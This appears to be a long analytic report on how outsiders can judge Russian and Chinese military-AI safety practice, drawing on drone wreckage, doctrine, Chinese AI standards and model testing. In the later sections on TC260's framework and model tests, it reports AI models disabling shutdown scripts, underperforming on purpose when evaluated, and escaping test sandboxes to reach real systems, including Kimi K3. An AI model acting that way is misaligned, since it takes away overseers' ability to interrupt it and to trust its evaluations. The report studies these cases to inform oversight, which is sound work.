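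Outsiders would learn more from accounts of exercises. When an officer rejects the AI's plan, the useful details are what he noticed, whether he could halt the system, and how his superiors treated him afterwards. *PLA Daily* might publish such a story only as propaganda, but even from a staged one, officers would learn that they may overrule the machine.

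## Comparing Russian doctrine with Russian weapons

Russia gives assurances about the commander's final authority similar to those in *PLA Daily*. Many of its drones come down in Ukraine, where engineers take them apart, and the wreckage can sometimes show whether anybody could have stopped a drone after launch. Outsiders can't check China's assurances this way, because China has not fought a war since it began building AI into its weapons.

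### What Russia has promised

In August 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry announced a department for bringing AI into weapons development, according to CNA's *ARMY 2022 Recap* (2022). In the same year it adopted a concept for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an essay by Gerald Mako, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability. In a 2025 paper for the UN, Russia cited the concept in a passage on how its forces obey the laws of war but did not quote it. The citation alone does not show that the ministry is careful, because a careless one would also have reason to cite such a document.

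Russia's papers for the UN are more specific. In 2024 Russia wrote that an autonomous weapon's control system should let a human operator "or the upper-level control system" change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. It also suggested that operators monitor such weapons continuously and can end a mission in an emergency. But the paper leaves the form of human control to each state and accepts "means other than direct control". Its list of acceptable means includes reliability, limits on targets, flight time and area, trained operators, control over production, and testing in real operating conditions. By that standard, a state could claim human control over a weapon that nobody can communicate with after launch.

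The 2024 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is also narrow, covering only fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. The Russian term for a loitering munition, a drone that circles and then dives on a target, is барражирующий боеприпас, and боеприпас is an ordinary word for ordnance. Russia could therefore argue that its attack drones fall outside the definition. The 2025 paper closes this gap by applying the same requirement for intervention and deactivation to all weapons with AI.

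In a June 2026 working paper, Russia (2026) kept "timely intervention and deactivation" as one of several possible methods of control. It removed the sentence that made this a requirement for the control system, along with the mention of continuous monitoring by an operator. This may be a retreat, but Russia also refers readers to its 2025 paper for its principles, so the changes don't prove that it has withdrawn them.

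The same paper rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective terms that don't belong in the negotiations, but lists greater reliability among the methods of human control. Russia seems willing to call its weapons reliable but not to let other states define what that means. The paper also points out that the Geneva Conventions' rule on reviewing new weapons does not require states to publish the results. Russia's draft AI law of March 2026 exempts defence and security, so it would give outsiders no other way to check.

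Opposing an international rule is weak evidence about practice at home. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a conference on the UN convention restricting certain conventional weapons gave experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany also resisted a binding treaty. The agency also reported that American and Russian delegates had together removed from a UN draft the requirement that a person verify targets chosen by AI before a strike.

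### What Russian officers write

*Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the Defence Ministry's theoretical journal, is the nearest Russian equivalent to the Chinese journals. Like theirs, its articles are not binding on drone units. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy* summarizes a 2021 article that lists seven uses for AI, including fire control that finds and tracks flying objects.

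Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* is more helpful on human control. It found Defence Ministry researchers who reserve goal-setting for humans for now but say people could hand over more functions as AI systems grow. That is looser than the Chinese formula, in which the commander always decides. In December 2022, ten months into the invasion, Vladimir Putin said that weapons that operate quickly and almost automatically had proved the most efficient, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022).

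### The V2U and its missing modem

On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence described the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run neural networks on board. It had only one satellite navigation module and navigated by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain.

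That version could communicate with its operators. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a two-way link over the mobile phone network, and United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. Kateryna Bondar's 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications. The study concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

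The drone's Jetson computer shows only what the drone could do, since it could be matching terrain photographs rather than looking for targets. CSIS cautions that such components don't confirm autonomy. Its count of 705 "AI-relevant" parts in Russian drones includes memory chips, motion sensors and every processor that could in theory run AI.

The missing modem is much stronger evidence, but it concerns control after launch rather than who chose the target. A drone with no link could still fly to a place an officer picked beforehand, as many cruise missiles do. A single drone built without a link is enough to show that Russia launched a weapon nobody could recall, though engineers would need to rule out a radio lost in the crash, for example by checking for an empty mount or loose antenna cables. A few such drones would not show that every V2U lacked a link. If engineers had examined five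 random V2Us from late 2025 and found no modem in any, up to 45% of the others could still have had one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The V2U's software is the best guide to how it selects targets. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program that draws boxes around objects in an image and assigns each to a category it has learned. CSIS says the drone recognizes things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is odd because YOLOv5 is built to classify. If the engineers recovered the trained network, they could read its list of categories. A list of tanks and howitzers would suggest that somebody had limited the targets, while "person" or "car" would suggest that the drone might attack civilians. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that armoured vehicles and howitzers are well within such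 a system's capabilities, but suspects that the Ukrainian assessment leaves out a lot of nuance. Even the full list would not show how high the program's confidence score must be before the drone attacks.

Behaviour in combat could fill some of the gap. CSIS describes a case in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets. But drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. An outsider would also need the mission file from one of them to know the original plan. Stronger evidence would be a drone without a link hitting a vehicle that had arrived after launch, because only the drone could have chosen that target.

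Some V2Us very likely flew in late 2025 without any means of recall. They probably also selected their own targets, though this is less certain.

### One source, many reports

Almost everything public about the V2U began with Ukrainian intelligence. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, repeats the Ukrainian report, as do the news accounts. CSIS adds interviews, mostly with Ukrainian soldiers and specialists, and its own monitoring of more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, but it takes its component data from the Ukrainian agency's database.

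Ukraine is a party to the war and has reasons to make Russian drones look frightening and full of Western chips, since both strengthen its case for weapons and sanctions. Those motives matter most for claims that rest on interpretation, such as the claim that a drone "selects targets". A photograph of a circuit board is harder to dispute, and the manufacturer can often recognize its own product. The agency did hedge some of its interpretations, writing that the single navigation module "likely" meant that Russia had given up on satellite navigation. Accounts also differ on the board that holds the Jetson, which the agency called a Leetop A203 and CSIS calls an A603. Russia may have changed the part, or someone may have copied the name wrongly.

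Major General Vladyslav Klochkov was less cautious about an upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone that also carries a Jetson. He called it "a digital predator" that decides and strikes without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that the computer "is believed" to enable target recognition. The hardware is much the same in both accounts, so the extra confidence comes from the general.

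### Autonomy as a sales pitch

Russian officials and manufacturers both exaggerate the role of AI in Russian weapons, but for different reasons. In *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (TASS, 2022), the head of the new AI department said that AI "is present in all weapons". From 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt promoted swarms that would divide tasks among themselves and an AI-assisted workstation for operators of its Orion drone. CSIS found no evidence that the swarms ever reached the front, and Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found no advanced onboard computer. The wreckage can't show whether the workstation worked, because the workstation stays on the ground in Russia. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

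ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet loitering munition, said the drone had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. Their judgement deserves some weight because it makes the Russian weapon seem less alarming, although soldiers may also enjoy belittling an enemy's technology. A Lancet operator gave a more modest account than the company's, saying that he switches on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach and it "takes over and does the job".

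An inflated claim of autonomy can make a program look more reckless than it is. People were still flying Kronshtadt's drones, but a reader who believed the company's brochures would have concluded that Russia had handed decisions to machines. According to International Policy Digest, Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military robotics, said in late 2025 that early AI autonomy was in use but adapted poorly to changing conditions. The publication also noted that most systems in the war still relied on human operators.

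The most common weapons fit that view. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Operators of the cheap Molniya pick a target and lock on to it. The drone can then finish the attack even if jamming breaks the link, so the operator may be unable to call it off if a bus drives into view. The drone itself would not recognize the bus, because it tracks a moving patch of contrast without identifying the object.

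### Where the weapons contradict the papers

The table sets the promises in Russia's 2025 paper beside the evidence from Ukraine.

| What the paper calls for or lists | Evidence from Ukraine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, or a higher-level system, can intervene and deactivate | Late-2025 V2Us had no link | Contradicted for the V2U |
| Limits on flight time and area | The V2U's battery lasts up to an hour | Consistent, but physics would impose a limit anyway |
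| Limits on types of targets | The V2U's categories are not public | Unknown |
| Control over production of parts | US firms made about 57% of recovered AI-capable processors | Contradicted, if it means control over how the parts are made |
| Tests in real operating conditions | Drones improved through use at the front | Consistent on a loose reading |
| The officer who orders the attack is responsible | None | Hardware can't show this |

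Russia could answer the contradiction in the first row by saying that limits on a drone's range and targets are another form of control. Its paper accepts this in general, but also says that the control system should allow for human intervention, which is impossible with a drone that has no receiver. The contradiction concerns one type of drone, the V2U, and nobody outside Russia knows how many of them it has used.

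The row on testing is the most troubling for judging safety practice. Testing in real operating conditions could mean trials on a range with jamming and bad weather, or firing the weapon at Ukrainians and observing the results. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If engineers used that failure to retrain the software, they were learning from incidents, but at the risk of anyone near the debris. CSIS says Russia continued to develop the V2U in combat despite civilian casualties. Reports of tests before deployment are secret, so outsiders can read them only if someone leaks a contractor's files.

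Hardware also can't show how its operators intend to use it. Many Russian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't break, so the operator can watch and abort until the last second. Mako points out that Russian crews have used these same drones to hunt civilians. This conduct is grave, but the operators were in control and did what they meant to do, so it isn't evidence that Russia's AI malfunctions or escapes control.

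### What war does to the evidence

Jamming gives any army a reason to remove a data link, and the V2U's link ran through Ukraine's phone network, so Ukraine could cut it. The missing modem is therefore weaker evidence of a careless culture than it would be in peacetime. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a war with heavy jamming 50% of careless programs and 20% of careful ones would field a drone without a link. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so seeing such a drone raises a 50% estimate of carelessness to 71%. With peacetime figures of 20% and 1%, the ratio would be 20 and the estimate would rise to 95%.

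Ukraine faces the same pressure from jamming. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that, around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces tested drones that killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. If both armies made the same choice, jamming explains more of it than anything peculiar to Russian institutions does.

Russia sometimes kept its drones under human control when it had an alternative to autonomy. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian operators steered some long-range drones in real time over Starlink, the American satellite network, until Ukraine acted to restrict this in February 2026. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also both turned to fibre-optic drones after struggling with machine learning at the front. Operators probably wanted the link because it made the drones hit more often, but it also preserved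 human control.

Weapons rushed into the war also don't show how Russia tests the weapons it builds slowly. A V2U is a crude, cheap aircraft that its makers can change in weeks, while an early-warning system for nuclear forces takes years to build. According to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*, the arms program for 2027–2036 includes wide use of AI, lists nuclear forces among its priorities, and calls for coordinating new weapons with the development of test ranges. Trials at those ranges would be better evidence of peacetime care than weapons recovered in Ukraine, if outsiders could learn which systems fail and what happens to them afterwards.

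## Reading Chinese AI rules, standards and Party documents

Russia's draft AI law openly exempts defence and security. China publishes far more rules, standards and policy papers on AI, but most are for civilian companies. Foreign readers have to work out whether they can learn anything about the PLA from a text written for chatbot makers. They also have to decide whether the text is about safety or security, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) can mean either.

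### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers freedom from danger of any kind, including food safety (食品安全) and national security (国家安全). Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they don't always make the same choice. Both translations appear on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). 安全 is "Safety" in the framework's title but "Cybersecurity" in the official English name of TC260, China's main standards committee for AI. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, many people saw a change of priorities, but the two names would be identical in a literal Chinese translation.

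The translation of anquan affects what an analyst concludes. A defence company might advertise for someone to carry out 安全评估, an anquan assessment. The new employee might look for dangerous malfunctions, check whether hackers can get in, or make sure that the system never contradicts the Party on Taiwan. Only the first two jobs belong to safety practice. A reader who sees only the translation "AI safety assessor" can't tell that the job might be any of the three.

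Neighbouring words usually help show which sense of 安全 is meant. 失控 (loss of control), 可靠性 (reliability) and 鲁棒性 (robustness) point to engineering, 漏洞 (vulnerability) points to hackers, and 意识形态 (ideology) or 违法信息 (illegal information) points to censorship. The phrase 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), which TC260 lists among its guiding principles, is easy to misread. It can sound like human control over AI, but Chinese officials have also used it for years to describe computers and software that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with.

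Even a list of risks can mix these meanings. TC260 names 17 "inherent" risks of AI, including models that deceive their testers, biased training data and stolen model weights. The list also includes export controls that "individual countries" use to cut off chips and software. These fit the list in Chinese, because losing access to chips is a danger too, but anyone who counted all 17 as AI safety concerns in the English sense would wrongly include a complaint about American trade policy.

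### What seventeen companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a pledge on AI anquan, a word that can mean safety or security. The official English version used both words, "AI safety and security". The companies proposed a system for testing their models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" to foreign thinking about how to prevent catastrophes.

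Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and Party language, thought this was wishful. He pointed to the standards for generative AI that China released in March 2025. Under these standards, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" are listed first. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standards, so Colville concluded that they probably understood the pledge in the same way, with political security first.

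The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. No company can legally launch a public chatbot in China without satisfying the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and a regulator writing standards would naturally invite the biggest developers. So those developers would have taken part whether or not they meant to keep the pledge.

Colville's test is more convincing. He asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave a stock answer about the government's good work, while Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also praised official policy. This one question was enough to show that the companies had put the content rules into practice. The test doesn't show whether they also kept their promise to test for more dangerous behaviour, because a company can have a second bank of questions that outsiders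 never see.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) gave Carnegie's reading of a later document, the second version of the framework. They found growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-weight models. They agreed with Colville that control over political content had driven China's binding AI rules so far, and thought this unlikely to change. The two readings are therefore closer than they first appear, since Colville describes what companies have to do now and Carnegie describes what official advisers worry about and may require later.

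It is harder to establish how seriously officials take that worry. Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, partly because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations a week later. If so, it is less likely to be a show for foreigners, although both early versions came with an official English translation. However, *AI Safety in China #24*, by the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, reports that a think tank with state links acknowledged that advanced AI might escape control but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The most likely explanation for both findings is that the concern is genuine but ranks below growth and political control.

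### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has published the framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

| Version | On loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | None |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | None |
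| 3.0, September 2026 | Some existing models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken out of tests | None, though regulators may use it as a yardstick |

The first version of the framework treated loss of control as a future risk that nobody could rule out, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The second version added countermeasures. According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

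In the third version, TC260 describes some model risks as already occurring. A box in the section on model risks describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and others that deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being evaluated. Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded on real outside systems. TC260 wrote that such behaviour makes it harder to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system and that evaluations can be trusted. A military operator of AI agents would face the same problems.

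However, TC260 attributes these cases to "relevant industry reports" and doesn't name the models or the testers. The last case resembles the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the American model-sharing platform. The box shows that TC260 follows foreign news closely, like the Chinese engineers who repeat American complaints about AI, but it is very weak evidence that any Chinese body has run such tests.

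The order of priorities also matters, and TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority". In the preface, it writes that AI has begun to improve itself and calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether this will outrun human foresight and control. That sentence may reflect an official's real concern, but it assigns no one a task.

No version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. In a Chinese television interview that 华侨网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as guidance that regulators can still measure companies against. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding law.

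The framework can still turn into standards, and the prefix of a standard's number shows its formal status. GB alone marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z guidance. The prefix can understate a standard's force. The content standards of March 2025 are GB/T, but a company that ignores them will struggle to get its chatbot approved. An analyst should therefore also ask whether an official checks compliance before a product can launch. Officials do check for political content, but so far nobody appears to check for loss of control.

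### Rules for agents and a phrase from Xi

AI agents may change that. Early in 2026 an agent program called OpenClaw spread quickly in China, and several state bodies issued warnings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plugins and agents that misread what their users want. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (the program's symbol is a lobster) and warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Both warnings were about anquan, but only the first had much to do with whether the agent works properly.

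TC260 followed with a 90-page report that lists 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as leaked data and unauthorized tool use, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene.

In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning ministry and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It calls for developers to get better at discovering, interrupting and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and it gives users the final decision. In two versions of the same Reuters report, the Straits Times calls the policy "guidelines" and the Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* calls it "rules". Those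 words imply different duties, so an analyst should read the Chinese text and look for a penalty clause.

A mandatory national standard for agent safety would settle the matter for the products it covers. The Tribune reports that China has begun drafting one, and that Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world. Drafting can take years, and companies may persuade the drafters to soften the standard. This happened to the 2026 regulation on AI companions. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures".

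At an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch both its intrinsic and its derivative risks. Those two terms match categories in TC260's framework, so his speechwriters have probably picked up the committee's vocabulary. People near the leadership were already concerned about control before then. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the previous year's conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned there that AI might escape control by improving itself.

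A leader's speech isn't law, but subordinates are expected to study it and show that they have. Xi's phrase will therefore turn up in the newsletters of universities, arms companies and perhaps PLA units. An outsider who doesn't know this might read one of these newsletters as a reaction to something that went wrong at the institute.

### The Wuhan dispatches

Readers of Chinese argued over a case of this kind in 2022. That October, ProPublica and Vanity Fair published a joint article on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies coronaviruses and other dangerous pathogens. The article drew heavily on Toy Reid, a researcher for Republican staff on a US Senate committee. Reid had studied reports that Communist Party branches at the institute posted on its website before the pandemic, and he thought a trained reader could see signs in them of a safety emergency in November 2019.

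In one report, dated 12 November, a Party branch compared opening a stored tube of virus to opening Pandora's box. It then praised Party members for rushing to the front line. In Reid's translation, they had done so every time "this" had happened, which suggests repeated accidents. Other readers of Chinese thought the phrase meant that they had done so whenever the dangerous work had to be done.

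Another report described a visit a week later by an official responsible for safety and security at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the institute's parent body. He conveyed "important" instructions from national leaders and spoke of a "complex and grave situation". Reid and the article treated this as a possible sign that Beijing was responding to an event at the laboratory. Critics replied that both are stock phrases that officials use about all kinds of work in ordinary times. The official's field was also anquan, so even a real problem could have been theft, fire or leaked secrets.

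ProPublica then asked three outside language experts to review the disputed passage about Party members. All three found Reid's version plausible and the Chinese ambiguous. One produced a similar translation, while the other two would have translated the passage as a reference to the dangers of daily work. ProPublica kept the article online and revised it to show how uncertain the reading was.

The dispute shows how little the wording of Party branch reports can prove by itself. A branch writes these reports to demonstrate that its members are brave and loyal, so it has a reason to describe their work as terrifying. The dispute doesn't help to show where the pandemic began, because a laboratory could hold a routine safety meeting in the same month as a leak, and an official could sound alarmed at a laboratory that had never had a leak.

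Counting would have been a better guide than intuition. An analyst could check how often the suspicious phrase occurs in the same institute's reports from earlier years and in similar institutes' reports from the same month. If it appears in 30 of 40 reports with no known accident behind them, its likelihood ratio as evidence of an accident is at most 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, even if every report that follows an accident contains it. An initial 10% probability of an accident would then rise to at most 13%. If the phrase appeared in only one of the 40, the ratio could be as high as 40, and the probability could reach 82%.

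The same check would work for a PLA institute whose newsletter says its staff have studied Xi's important instructions on keeping AI under human control. A dated change of procedure, the name of a suspended system or an unexplained new head of testing would deserve much more attention than that phrase.

### Whether any of this reaches a secret program

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The article doesn't mention the PLA, but a model on a closed military network isn't a public service, so a state-owned arms company can build a language model for a PLA command post without following these rules.

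The framework has the same limit. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies the first version as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government. In the risk sections of version 3.0, the closest reference to military equipment is a passage on unmanned swarms, where the failure of one machine could spread to the rest. The passage mentions swarms alongside warehouses, road traffic and production lines.

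The Central Military Commission governs the armed forces through its own regulations. China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both leave the protection of military networks and data to the commission. Military equipment has its own standards, whose numbers begin with GJB, and outsiders can read only some of them. Readers therefore can't tell from TC260's publications whether the PLA has stricter rules on AI agents than any civilian company or no rules at all.

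The police and the Ministry of State Security are government ministries, so the military exception doesn't cover them. But rules for public services don't cover a surveillance model that police officers use internally. Four articles of an AI law proposed by scholars at Nanjing University would restrict the state's own use of AI. In April 2026, though, state media published arguments that China isn't ready for a general AI law.

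Work on civilian rules may still influence secret programs through the people involved. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and another from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security. If these bodies help write the standards, some of their staff probably know what good testing involves. In January 2026 the PLA's NUDT published a paper on defending models against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits. The paper is direct evidence of relevant skill inside a military institution, although the same technique would also help with censorship, such as stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen.

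Universities and contractors offer another way to learn about secret programs. Measures that ten Chinese government bodies issued in April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. The duty applies to the institution, so a civilian university that also designs drones for the PLA should now have such a committee. Outsiders could check whether the committee exists and who sits on it, but they would have more trouble learning whether it sees the secret projects.

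Finally, civilian rules may affect military models through training. A PLA unit that downloads a Chinese model also gets the refusals its developer trained into it, unless the unit retrains it. That could make the model less reliable for military work. When Colville's group asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratization, the model replied that no such process exists. An intelligence officer who asked the same model how Taiwanese voters would react to a blockade might also get the official line. The regulator would count this behavior as anquan, but for the officer it would be a fault, and possibly a dangerous one.

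Once the mandatory agent standard has a number, analysts can search for it in PLA purchasing notices. A military buyer who cites it would have chosen to apply a civilian safety rule, which would be much better evidence of military safety practice than the rule's existence. Few buyers may cite the civilian standard, since the PLA could write its own military standard (GJB).

### What tests of Chinese models have found

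Outsiders can check some civilian promises by testing the models. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

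Those scores measure capability. The tests also gave evidence about care, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, however, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. The assessment therefore doesn't show that Moonshot is more careless than its American competitors, and it doesn't compare how often each model would refuse in normal use.

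The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped a British government testing environment, a finding made by the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security. By September, the Reuters report had shortened this to say that the model bypassed the British institute's sandbox, so a reader could easily think the institute had discovered the escape. The August Straits Times article adds that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have been involved in similar breaches, so an escape doesn't distinguish Chinese developers from American ones.

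Still, a Chinese model had already done this a month before TC260 described it in its box. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. As The Tribune reports it, she didn't say whether any Chinese model had prompted the remark.

Concordia AI runs a platform that tests leading models from several countries for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The headline of its report for the first quarter of 2026, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates". In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such indices can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't changed. They also cover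 American models, so the headlines don't describe Chinese companies alone.

An earlier report from the platform, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, did compare developers. Risk stayed low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax it rose early and later declined, at least in cyber offence. Concordia AI's unflattering findings about Chinese models are more believable because it belongs to TC260's new working group and depends on good relations in Beijing, so it has little reason to make those models look bad.

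Chinese state testers publish less. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But it anonymizes the results it publishes, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark. In 2025 it published results only on hallucination and the security of coding models, less than its 2024 plan had covered. As with the drone paper that left out one of its planned results, the gap could have an innocent explanation. The academy has the benchmark, though, so it may also have run the missing tests and withheld the results.

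The tests suggest that Chinese developers follow the rules that a regulator checks but do less about dangers that appear only in guidance. This conclusion is tentative because the tests covered only a handful of models and companies can change quickly. By late October, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter read "Kimi curbs cyber offense", so Moonshot seems to have tightened its model within about three months of the joint assessment. But anyone who downloaded the July weights can keep using them, so a military buyer may never get that fix.

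### If China restricts its model weights

Much of this testing depends on Chinese companies publishing their weights, and they may soon publish fewer. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on some public measure. While the draft is pending, exporters of these technologies have to register in advance.

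It isn't clear that posting weights online would count as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover such releases. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The draft exempts technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to release their next models before it takes effect.

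An outside tester can question a model that runs on its developer's servers, but cannot retrain it, remove its safeguards or watch how it behaves inside a closed network. The two institutes that assessed Kimi K3, for example, published their assessment before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. According to TechInformed, they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of the model's ability rested on ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error.

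Restricting weights could also make AI safer. UK AISI notes that once a developer releases weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. A licensing office that refused to release a dangerous model would be using the authority to stop, one of the six parts of safety practice. But ChinaTalk reads the controls on leading models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and the draft would also restrict a harmless model that ranked high enough. An analyst shouldn't count the draft as evidence of concern for safety unless the ministry rejects an application because of what a model can do.

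Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open weights, and that its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would cut off access instead of sharing what happened (Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Outsiders would then lose access to new models when they most wanted to examine them.

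The DeepSeek models that PLA buyers asked for in 2025 are still available to everyone. None of DeepSeek's models had more than two trillion parameters when the draft appeared, though ChinaTalk expects the company's next release to exceed that. If DeepSeek then failed to get a licence, a PLA unit could install a model that foreign testers had never run on their own machines.

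## Using staff movements, defectors and leaked files

When a PLA unit installs a new model, some of its staff know whether anyone tested it first. A few insiders have defected from secret programs and told foreign governments what they knew, and hackers have published the private messages of many more. Outsiders can also track such people through the employers they list on their papers, the jobs their institutes advertise, and when they stop publishing.

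### Affiliations and job advertisements

The affiliations listed on a person's papers over several years show how their career has moved. If an engineer publishes on test methods from a civilian university in 2023 and lists a PLA test base as their affiliation in 2025, the base has probably gained someone who knows how to run trials, though it may have given them other work. A move from a drone maker to the institute that evaluates its drones would be less reassuring, because the engineer would be judging former colleagues' work.

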